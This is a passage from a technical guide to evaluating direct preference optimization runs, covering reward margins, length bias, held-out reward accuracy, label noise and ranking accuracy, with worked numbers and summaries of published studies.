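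SimPO's margin also needs care when read as a prediction. With a gamma of 1 and a margin of zero, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances don't add up to one. Gamma is better understood as a way to push the margin higher. The push still has half its maximum strength when the gap in log-likelihood reaches $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 nats per token at the settings in the table, and it continues beyond that point, although *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes it as ending there.

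To compare two runs, score the same held-out pairs with both final models and one common reference model, normally the model from which both runs started. Two measures then cover all of these losses:

$$h = \ell_c - \ell_r, \qquad \bar h = \frac{\ell_c}{n_c} - \frac{\ell_r}{n_r}$$

The first is in nats per pair and equals the logged margin divided by beta for DPO, hinge and IPO, if the software sums over tokens. Hugging Face's manual doesn't say whether its IPO loss sums over tokens, so recomputing one pair by hand is a useful check. The second is in nats per token. For SimPO, it equals the difference between the margin and the reference model's margin on the same pair, divided by beta. In the worked pair, the reference model's SimPO margin is −0.48, so the gain is 0.23 and $\bar h$ is 0.115. The log-ratios give the same answer: −0.06 − (−0.175) = 0.115.

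Runs with different labels are harder to compare. Stranges and Yang trained a model on pairs ranked by two different scoring systems, and treated the larger fall in DPO loss, 0.0059 against 0.0020, as evidence for their own system. But a loss can also fall further because the labels are easier to predict. Both falls were also very small. If every pair had the same margin, a drop of 0.0059 from 0.693 would correspond to a margin of 0.012, or a predicted preference of 50.3%.

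### What the average hides

Suppose nine pairs have a margin of −0.1 and a tenth has a margin of 20. The policy ranks only the tenth pair correctly, so the accuracy is 10%, and the median margin is −0.1. Yet the average margin is 1.91, which looks healthy, and the loss is 0.67, slightly better than at the start of training.

Accuracy can also be high when the average margin is negative. If nine pairs have a margin of 0.5 and one has a margin of −20, the accuracy is 90%, but the average margin is −1.55 and the loss is 2.43. A single mislabelled or damaged pair could cause this.

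Logging the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the margin reveals both patterns. The median shows the margin of a typical pair, and the 5th percentile shows whether a few pairs are badly wrong. When the average is far above the median, the pairs with the largest margins are worth reading first.

A breakdown by source is equally useful, because many preference datasets combine several collections. Suppose 80% of the pairs compare two good answers of similar quality, with an average margin of 0.2 and an accuracy of 55%. The other 20% compare a strong model's answer with a very weak model's, with an average margin of 8 and an accuracy of 100%. The overall margin is 1.76 and the overall accuracy is 64%, which describe neither group. If a second run used equal shares of the two groups and had the same results on each, its average margin would be 4.1 and its accuracy 78%.

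### Length as a shortcut

Labellers often favour longer answers, so a policy can lower its loss by learning to favour length itself. A regression of the margin on the difference in length, with one data point per held-out pair, shows how much the rewards depend on it:

$$m_i = a + b\,(n_{c,i} - n_{r,i}) + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $a$ is the expected margin when both responses have the same length, and $b$ is the change in margin for each extra token in the chosen response. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.004. The expected margin is then 1.1 when the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and −0.5 when it is 200 tokens shorter. If chosen responses are 100 tokens longer on average, the average margin is 0.7, and length accounts for 0.4 of it.

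A positive slope isn't always a fault, since a longer answer may really be more complete. Accuracy on pairs whose chosen response is the shorter one is more informative. If it is below 50% while overall accuracy looks good, the policy is favoring longer responses even when the shorter one was chosen. Meng and colleagues found this pattern when they trained SimPO without dividing by length. Margins were negative for the training pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, whereas standard SimPO had positive margins at every length difference.

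They also measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, the last being close to the value before preference training. These correlations use the policy's probabilities, not the implicit rewards. Although DPO had a higher correlation than standard SimPO, the responses it generated were about as long or slightly shorter.

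In their scaling-law paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested the rewards more directly. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, sampled summaries for held-out prompts, and regressed the log-ratio of each summary on its length. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. It also explained more when a high beta kept the policy close to its reference model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or is tightly constrained.

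However, part of that relationship is automatic. A policy's own samples have a positive log-ratio on average, because that average is the KL divergence. Longer samples add up more tokens and so tend to have larger log-ratios, even if the policy has no preference for length. In preference pairs, longer responses usually have lower log-ratios, because both responses tend to lose probability during DPO and the losses add up over more tokens. A positive slope in the pair regression is therefore stronger evidence of a learned preference for length.

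Several losses are designed to remove the shortcut. R-DPO, one of the variants in Meng and colleagues' comparison, adds a multiple of the length difference to the margin inside the loss. TRL's `ld_alpha` setting reduces the weight of tokens beyond the two responses' shared length, and a value of zero ignores them. With either method, the logged margin may differ from the one in the loss, so the regression needs margins computed from the original formula.

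A slope of zero doesn't rule out bias, because optimization pressure can move to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The experiment didn't test implicit rewards, but the paper's theory also covers direct preference optimization. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a real fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the responses that the trained policy writes.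 Adding such features to the regression on the preference pairs at least shows which ones already predict the margin.

### Where in the response the margin arises

Because the margin is a sum over tokens, it can also be traced to particular parts of a response. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO adds up all the token-level terms before applying the sigmoid. A large gain in one place can therefore make up for no gain, or a loss, everywhere else. Their variant applies the sigmoid to each token or segment separately, then adds up the losses.

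Suppose each response in a pair has four segments, which contribute 2.0, 0, 0 and −0.5 to the margin. The total is 1.5, so the DPO loss is 0.20, and the pair has little further influence on training. If the loss is instead calculated for each segment and summed, it is 2.49, most of it from the three segments in which the policy hasn't learned to favour the chosen text. Oi and colleagues describe the choice between these losses as a choice of feedback length, the number of units in a response that are judged separately, which is one in DPO regardless of the response's length.

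Comparing the two responses token by token is awkward because the tenth token of one usually has nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. Plotting a running total of the log-ratio for each response avoids this problem. If the two lines separate within the first few tokens and then run parallel, the policy has mainly learned about how responses open, such as with a greeting, a format or a refusal. If the rejected line keeps falling after the chosen response has ended, the rejected response's extra length is producing much of the margin.

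The plot would also help diagnose failures like that of the Brazilian-Portuguese model, which never learned to refuse despite nearly perfect training metrics. If the two lines barely separate in the first few tokens and the margin builds up later, the policy has learned to tell the two texts apart without becoming much more likely to begin a refusal.

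## Judging reward accuracy on held-out pairs

Reward accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, not its size, so it avoids many of the distortions that make margins hard to interpret. On the training pairs, however, it soon stops being informative. In *Zephyr*, the technical report on Hugging Face's Zephyr models, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe perfect training accuracy after one epoch of DPO, which they interpret as strong overfitting. A model with 7 billion parameters can memorize which text was chosen in each of tens of thousands of pairs, and with enough passes over the data it could probably do so even if the labels were random.

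The overfitting did no visible harm in that case, since the best model on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored by GPT-4, had gone through three epochs of DPO. So a training accuracy near 100% doesn't show whether a model is good or should be discarded.

Training accuracy is somewhat informative during the first epoch because the trainer normally scores each batch before updating on it, when the policy hasn't yet trained on those pairs. From the second epoch on, it also reflects memorization. If it jumps at an epoch boundary while held-out accuracy stays the same, the policy is probably memorizing pairs. This reasoning fails if the dataset repeats prompts or responses, because the policy may have already seen part of a "new" pair.

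Some setups don't report held-out accuracy unless the user adds it. In the sample log from Thinking Machines, the only entry marked as a test measurement is a negative log-likelihood.

### Building the held-out set

All pairs for a prompt should go in the same set, either training or held-out. In the film-review data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each prompt is the opening of a review and has four continuations, which form six pairs. If someone holds out a random 10% of the pairs, the chance that none of the other five pairs for a held-out pair's prompt is in the training set is one in 100,000. A policy trained on pairs in which A beats B and B beats C can then rank A above C from memory.

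Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem in a weaker form. A practical method is to group prompts that share long runs of words or have very similar embeddings, then assign each group entirely to training or testing. Turns from the same conversation belong in one group. Stock responses need a separate check, because a refusal that was chosen many times in training is easy to recognize even under a new prompt.

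Test data can overlap with training data even when the two come from different datasets. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on UltraFeedback, and used the Nectar dataset as one test on unfamiliar data. They say that Nectar takes some of its prompts from those two datasets. The test is still useful because the responses come from other models, but the trained models may have already seen some of the prompts.

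Each held-out pair should be stored with its source, topic and annotator so that accuracy can be broken down later. Accuracy also depends on how the pairs were made. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues took the response with the highest GPT-4 score as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the task harder. If a model ranks the best response above the second-best in 60% of pairs, above the third in 75% and above the worst in 90%, its accuracy is 75% on pairs built this way and 90% on pairs that always use the worst response as the rejected one.

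### Baselines that an accuracy has to beat

Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. An untrained policy also scores 50% if ties count as half correct, as in the definition Razin and colleagues use to compare reward models.

A more demanding baseline is the rule "prefer the longer response". Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has more tokens, counting ties as half. If the rule scores 64%, a reward accuracy of 70% is only 6 percentage points above the baseline. The rule can do well on synthetic data because the judges are biased towards long answers. The regression of margins on length then shows whether the policy also relies on length.

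Surface features other than length can also inflate reward accuracy. When a large model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response, as in the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, a reward that only detects which response came from the weaker model can come close to 100% accuracy. A simple classifier trained on word counts gives a rough estimate of the accuracy that such features alone can achieve.

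The most informative baseline is an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs from the same starting model. Suppose the implicit reward reaches 70% accuracy. If the explicit model reaches 78%, the labels contain a pattern that the policy has not learned. If it also reaches only 70%, noisy labels become a more likely explanation, although both models could lack the ability to judge the task. According to Lin and colleagues, an explicit model with 2 billion parameters took about 12 GPU-hours to train on UltraFeedback, and one with 7 billion took 36. Their DPO runs took roughly twice as long.

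Comparing explicit and implicit reward models is fair only if both are tuned. When Lin and colleagues tried several settings for each with Gemma-7B, validation accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit one. The best settings were 0.9 points apart, but comparing the best explicit model with the worst DPO run would have shown a gap of 3.3 points.

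### Sampling error

For an accuracy $s$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Held-out pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 64 | ± 11.2 points |
| 255 | ± 5.6 points |
| 512 | ± 4.0 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.9 points |

In Thinking Machines' sample log, accuracy is 56.9% on 255 pairs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 63%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Estimates for subsets are even less certain. If 512 pairs are split evenly among eight topics, each topic has only 64, and differences of 10 points between topics could easily be due to chance.

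The formula gives too narrow an interval when several pairs share a prompt, because a policy that misranks one is likely to misrank the others. If the correlation between pairs of the same prompt is 0.3 and each prompt has six pairs, 600 pairs carry about as much information as 240 independent ones, and the interval widens from 3.7 to 5.8 points. Resampling whole prompts, rather than pairs, accounts for this correlation.

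Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing two separate accuracies, because only the pairs on which the models disagree matter. Suppose model A alone is right on 50 of 512 pairs and model B alone is right on 30. The difference is 20 pairs, or 3.9 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{512}\sqrt{50 + 30 - \frac{(50-30)^2}{512}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples gives a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is too large to detect the difference.

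Comparing many checkpoints on the same held-out set inflates the best score. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors on 512 pairs are independent, the highest measured accuracy will average about 74%. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but the selected checkpoint's accuracy still needs to be confirmed on pairs not used to select it.

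### The limit set by label noise

Labels are sometimes wrong, and a wrong label makes a correct ranking count as an error. Suppose every pair has a true preference, the policy ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly, and a random share $f$ of the labels is flipped. The policy agrees with a label in two cases: when it is right and the label is intact, and when it is wrong and the label is flipped too. The observed accuracy is therefore

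$$s = a(1-f) + (1-a)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{s-f}{1-2f}$$

Even a perfect policy scores only $1-f$. An observed accuracy of 70% can correspond to very different true accuracies:

| Share of labels flipped | True accuracy when 70% is observed | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 75% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |

The correction also magnifies sampling error, since it divides by $1-2f$. With 20% of labels flipped, the interval of ±4 points on 512 pairs becomes ±6.6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 77% and 90%. Differences between models grow by the same factor, so an observed gap of 3 points corresponds to a true gap of 5.

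Agreement between annotators gives an estimate of $f$. If two annotators each flip a share $f$ of labels independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability $(1-f)^2 + f^2$. OpenAI reported that the labellers for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, as did the researchers on its earlier summarization project. This rate implies that $f$ is about 16%. Under these assumptions, a perfect policy would match 84% of the labels, which is higher than the agreement between annotators because only the label is noisy.

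For the Helpful and Harmless data, Anthropic found that its own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the pairs only about 63% of the time. The same calculation gives an $f$ of 24.5% and a ceiling of 75.5%. Lin and colleagues' implicit reward model based on Gemma-7B averaged 75.3% on held-out pairs from this dataset. Taken literally, this score would mean the model had learned the true preferences almost perfectly.

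A more likely explanation is that the crowdworkers shared habits that the researchers did not, and the model learned them. Two groups disagree partly because of random mistakes and partly because their tastes differ, but the formula treats all disagreement as random. Suppose labellers choose the worse response in 20% of pairs because it is longer, and the policy learns to do the same. Its observed accuracy is 100%, although it ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, and the formula gives an impossible true accuracy of 133%. Any result above 100% by more than sampling error shows that the assumed noise rate is too high or that the policy has learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

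UltraFeedback is a clearer case of this problem, because GPT-4 scored all the responses. Having GPT-4 score them again would show how consistent it is, but not how often people would disagree with it. High held-out accuracy on such data means the policy has learned GPT-4's preferences. Checking a few hundred of the labels by hand is the only direct way to relate that accuracy to human preferences.

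### What majority labels hide

Some datasets collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority. This reduces random noise: with three independent votes and a flip rate of 20%, the majority label is wrong in about 10% of pairs. But votes can also split because people want different things, and then the majority label records a preference that many of them don't have.

In one invented dataset, 80% of people prefer the chosen response in every pair. In another, everyone agrees on 60% of the pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the other 40%. If each label is the vote of one randomly selected person, the best possible accuracy is 80% on both datasets. If each label is the majority vote of a large panel, the best possible accuracy is 100% on the first dataset but still about 80% on the second, because the label for a divided pair is close to a coin toss. A policy with 100% accuracy on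 the first dataset still ranks the two responses to every prompt in the opposite order from one person in five.

Measuring accuracy separately for each annotator helps to distinguish random slips from lasting disagreement. Suppose a policy agrees with 80% of the individual votes from five annotators who all labelled the same pairs. It might agree with each annotator 80% of the time, as random slips would produce, or it might always agree with four of them and never with the fifth. The fifth annotator may have misread the instructions, but may also represent a group of users whose preferences the majority label leaves out. Reading a few of that annotator's choices is usually enough to tell which explanation is right.

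When each pair has five votes, reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two pairs is also useful. Errors on unanimous pairs are the most serious. Accuracy near 50% on three-to-two pairs is much less worrying, and a large margin on such a pair is a worse sign than a slightly negative one.

Labels from a single judge can also hide disagreement between criteria. GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and Tunstall and colleagues used the mean score to choose the winner. In an invented example, a response rated 9 for helpfulness and 5 for honesty beats one rated 6 and 7. The label doesn't record this conflict, and the policy learns to give more helpful but less honest responses. If the separate ratings are still available, accuracy on pairs where the criteria point to different winners shows which criterion the policy favours.

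### How implicit and explicit rewards generalize

A held-out set from the training source tests the model on new prompts that resemble the training prompts. Users will send other kinds of prompts, and the policy's own responses will drift away from those in the data. The original DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, left open how well DPO generalizes under such shifts compared with an explicit reward function. Two later groups tested DPO's rewards directly.

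Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using Chatbot Arena conversations, the Helpful and Harmless data, and UltraFeedback as separate training sets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets, with three random seeds. Razin and colleagues trained their six models on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The table shows average accuracies. For Lin and colleagues, these are averages over their nine combinations of model and training set.

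| Study | Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Three datasets in turn | Same dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| | | Five other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | | Same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| | RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
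| | | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In Lin and colleagues' results, changing the dataset affects accuracy more than the type of reward does. When the models are tested on other datasets, accuracy falls by about 10 points for explicit rewards and about 13 for implicit ones. In the most extreme case, Gemma-2B trained on Arena conversations, the implicit reward was right on 73% of held-out Arena pairs but only 52% of Helpful and Harmless pairs, where the explicit reward was right on 54%. A good score on one dataset is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on another, for either type of reward.

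The explicit models were nonetheless more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on other datasets, against 52% on the datasets they were trained on. To isolate the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one thing at a time with Gemma-2B. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. In a separate test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward was more accurate after each change. The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate elsewhere. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the implicit version of the Arena-trained Gemma-2B averaged 60.1% and the explicit one 56.3%.

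The two studies disagree about familiar data. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, whereas Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 2.7 points. The amount of training data may explain much of this difference. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 pairs and Lin and colleagues about 100,000, so implicit rewards may need more data to catch up. The models and settings also differed. Razin and colleagues tested on only 200 pairs, and their error ranges reflect variation between random seeds but not the choice of test pairs. Still, a gap of 10 points across six models is unlikely to be due to chance.

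The rewritten UltraFeedback responses give only weak support to Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording, since the gap is smaller on them than on the originals. The rewriting may also have removed some of the style differences that led GPT-4 to prefer one response, which would make the old labels fit less well. The maths results are much stronger evidence, because changing the benchmark reduced the implicit models' accuracy from 97% to chance and left the explicit models almost perfect.

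A smaller experiment tested the effect of wording alone. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, using four ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "My judgement: never". Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly on new prompts. When the responses were reworded as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy and the implicit ones fell to 2%. Random ranking would score about 50%, so training had caused the implicit models to reverse the correct order on the reworded responses.

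The cause is how the reward is computed. An explicit reward depends on the model's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. With an implicit reward, making "yes" more likely in some context takes probability from other words that fit there, including "certainly". Making "no" less likely can likewise raise the probability of "nope". Razin and colleagues prove a milder result for a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed internal representations. In that case, an implicit reward model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on tokens absent from training, while an explicit one can still generalize.

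A later paper, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), takes the opposite view. It describes implicit rewards as free of the distribution shift that affects explicit ones, because they stay aligned with the policy throughout training. They are aligned by definition, since they are computed from the policy's own probabilities, but this doesn't make them accurate on new responses, which the two comparisons measured.

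In the UltraFeedback runs, implicit rewards had an advantage on maths and code, and did better there than on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The reason is not settled. It may be that a correct and an incorrect solution are easier to tell apart than two acceptable chat replies, but Razin and colleagues leave the question to future work.

Developers can easily test for both kinds of shift before relying on an implicit reward for new data, for instance to label fresh pairs for another round of training. To test a change of response source, they can have a different model answer the held-out prompts and collect new labels. To test a change of wording, they can follow Razin and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 rewrite both responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. The researchers read 40 of the rewrites and found that 39 kept the original meaning. If the implicit reward loses much more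 accuracy on the rewrites than an explicit reward model does, the policy has probably learned particular phrases.

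## Checking whether the model itself ranks the chosen response higher

Reward accuracy compares how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the chosen response with how far it has moved on the rejected one. But the policy samples its answers from its own probabilities, without the reference model. Ranking accuracy also leaves out the reference model and measures the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The two measures can give different results for the same pair, as in this example with a beta of 0.1.

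| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −150 | −110 | −40 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −152 | −125 | −27 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.3 |

Before training, the rejected response's log-probability was 40 nats higher than the chosen one's. Training cut that gap to 27 nats, which gives a margin of 1.3 and a loss of 0.24. Reward accuracy depends only on the direction of that change, so the training log counts the pair as correct even though the policy is still about 500 billion times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

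### The loss needed to reverse a ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove how low the loss on a pair must go before the policy ranks it correctly. Let $D$ be the rejected response's lead under the reference model and $G$ the chosen response's lead under the policy, both in nats:

$$D = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad G = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}$$

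Rearranging the definition of the reward margin gives $m = \beta(G + D)$. The policy ranks the pair correctly when $G \ge 0$ (counting a tie as correct), which is the same condition as $m \ge \beta D$. The DPO loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ always falls as the margin rises, so the ranking is correct if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta D)$$

In the example, $D$ is 40, so the margin must exceed 4.0 and the loss must fall below 0.018. By then the pair has almost no influence on training, because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ that scales its gradient has also shrunk to 0.018.

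How hard the threshold is to reach depends heavily on beta. The last column gives the share of labellers who would have to prefer the chosen response for DPO's optimum to reach the required margin.

| Beta | Margin needed when $D = 40$ | Loss needed | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.000000002 | over 99.9999% |

Training has therefore not always failed when the model still ranks the rejected response higher. If 79% of labellers prefer the chosen response, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.3. With a beta of 0.1, the policy that achieves this minimum still favours the rejected response by 27 nats because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

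IPO has a stricter limit because its target is fixed, at 5 nats when $\tau = 0.1$. A policy with zero IPO loss on this pair would still favour the rejected response by 35 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking whenever the reference model's error exceeds the target.

### Observed and idealized accuracy

The same algebra gives what Chen and colleagues call idealized ranking accuracy, the accuracy of a policy that has optimized the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly with full knowledge of how labellers vote. If a share $q$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, the ideal policy's lead for it is

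$$G^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q} - D$$

They compared this ideal with four open chat models released between July 2023 and February 2024. The pairs came from AlpacaFarm's validation data, which has four human votes per pair. Because they didn't know every model's beta, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median ideal, first with raw probabilities and then with probabilities normalized by length.

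| Model | Observed, raw | Ideal, raw | Observed, normalized | Ideal, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The observed accuracies are striking, but the raw ideals look too high. The median ideal corresponds to a beta of 1. The calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of about 1,000 to 1, which at that beta adds only 6.9 nats to the chosen response's lead. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of these pairs correctly. To reach 99%, nearly all the other pairs would have to be within 7 nats of a tie, which is unlikely for responses dozens of tokens long. The calculation also inflates the ideal by treating four matching votes as near-certainty, since small panels are often unanimous by chance. Finally, the ideal assumes perfect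 training on the AlpacaFarm votes, but these models were trained on other data.

Comparing models before and after DPO avoids these problems. On AlpacaFarm, raw ranking accuracy went from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tülu 2. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless test pairs, it went from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr and from 46.7% to 46.1% for Tülu 2. Zephyr did little better on UltraFeedback, the source of its training data. That test required putting all four responses to a prompt in the right order, which random guessing achieves 4.2% of the time, and Zephyr went from 1.5% to 1.8%.

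One dataset of synthetic pairs was an exception. Zephyr's normalized accuracy on it was 95%, but GPT-2, which had no preference training, reached 82%.

### How few rankings change during training

Chen and colleagues tracked rankings during training for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, each trained on the Helpful and Harmless data with three random seeds. They sorted 1,000 training pairs into four groups by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each pair correctly. Margins grew steadily in every group except the pairs whose ranking went from correct to incorrect.

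In the Pythia run shown in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had been corrected when validation loss was lowest. Untrained Pythia 2.8B ranks about 47% of the training pairs correctly. If the run's reference model was similar, these corrections added at most about 5 points to ranking accuracy. Accuracy improved substantially only well after overfitting began, when the policy was probably memorizing pairs. At the best checkpoints, most of the correctly ranked pairs were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

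In one of the hardest pairs, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model gives the short reply a log-probability 457.6 nats higher. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ for the policy to reverse that order. The actual loss, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, above the starting value of 0.693.

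Some of the extreme values at the easy end are less credible. In one pair, the reference model supposedly gives the chosen response a log-probability 675.9 nats higher than the rejected response, "What is a twice-baked potato?". The rejected response has about ten ordinary tokens, which would need an average log-probability of roughly −68. Either the published text is incomplete or the score is wrong.

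All of these runs used the same dataset, and no one seems to have repeated the count of reversed pairs on a newer model. The theorem holds regardless of the model, but the number of pairs it affects varies from model to model.

### Scoring the same model with and without its reference

*RewardBench* (2024), a test for reward models, reports the accuracy of 14 DPO-trained models with and without the reference model. All 14 were less accurate without it, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. Zephyr-7b-beta fell from 75.4% to 64.5% and Tülu 2 7B from 76.1% to 61.3%. On *RM-Bench* (2024), another such test, four DPO models scored 57.5% to 62.1% with the reference model and 44.6% to 54.4% without it.

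In RewardBench, removing the reference model lowered accuracy most on safety pairs, by up to 48.7 points. On reasoning pairs, most models did slightly better without it. Many of those pairs are programs that differ by only one or two tokens, so there is less difference in length and style for the reference model to correct.

A good reference model can also make the correction unnecessary. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), removing the reference model did not consistently hurt an implicit reward model that picked the best of several sampled answers. The reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already gone through preference training and picked good answers by itself. The theorem predicts this, since a reference model that already ranks responses correctly leaves little to reverse.

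### The problem of length

The main objection to ranking accuracy is that it compares raw log-probabilities, which penalise longer responses. At about one nat per token, 40 extra tokens lower a chosen response's log-probability by about 40 nats, regardless of its quality. A model can also assign a higher probability to "You're welcome" than to any single long answer and still write long, helpful answers most of the time.

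Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this penalty and can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the chosen response in the worked example has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The policy then averages −1.01 nats per token on the chosen response and −1.25 on the rejected one, so it ranks the chosen response higher. The reference model's averages were −1.00 and −1.10, so by this measure the ranking was already correct before training.

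Researchers disagree about whether to compare responses by their summed or average token log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues prefer the average, and argue that DPO's reward doesn't match the likelihood that guides generation. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) also uses averages to test whether a policy ranks five candidate responses correctly, on the grounds that sums favour short responses. Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the normalized one means much in practice, because models generate text from raw probabilities and no one knows how to sample from length-normalized ones.

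Neither version works well for pairs of very different lengths. Counting only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10% avoids most of this problem but leaves a smaller sample. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does. They do not propose it as a measure of quality, and they point out that a model could learn to classify the pairs well and still write poor text.

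### Ranking accuracy and the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues measured how well a model ranks responses and how well it writes them at checkpoints during one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. They measured writing by win rate, with GPT-4 comparing the policy's answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Early in the run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss, which usually rises when a model overfits, was still falling at that point.

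In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's part of the loss by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. This changes the margin needed for a correct ranking to $\beta\gamma D$. For the worked pair, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 halves it to 2.0, and a $\gamma$ of 0 makes any loss below 0.693 enough. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, but not reliably when the reference model had less influence. They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. This is plausible, but both experiments used a single small model.

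Later results from Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, are also mixed on whether win rate tracks ranking accuracy. They proposed a DPO variant that puts more weight on misranked pairs and tested it on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. As they raised its beta on Llama-3-8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, peaked at a beta of around 3 and then fell together. But when they enlarged the batch from which the method estimates its target margin, from 16 pairs to 64, accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.9% to 22.1%.

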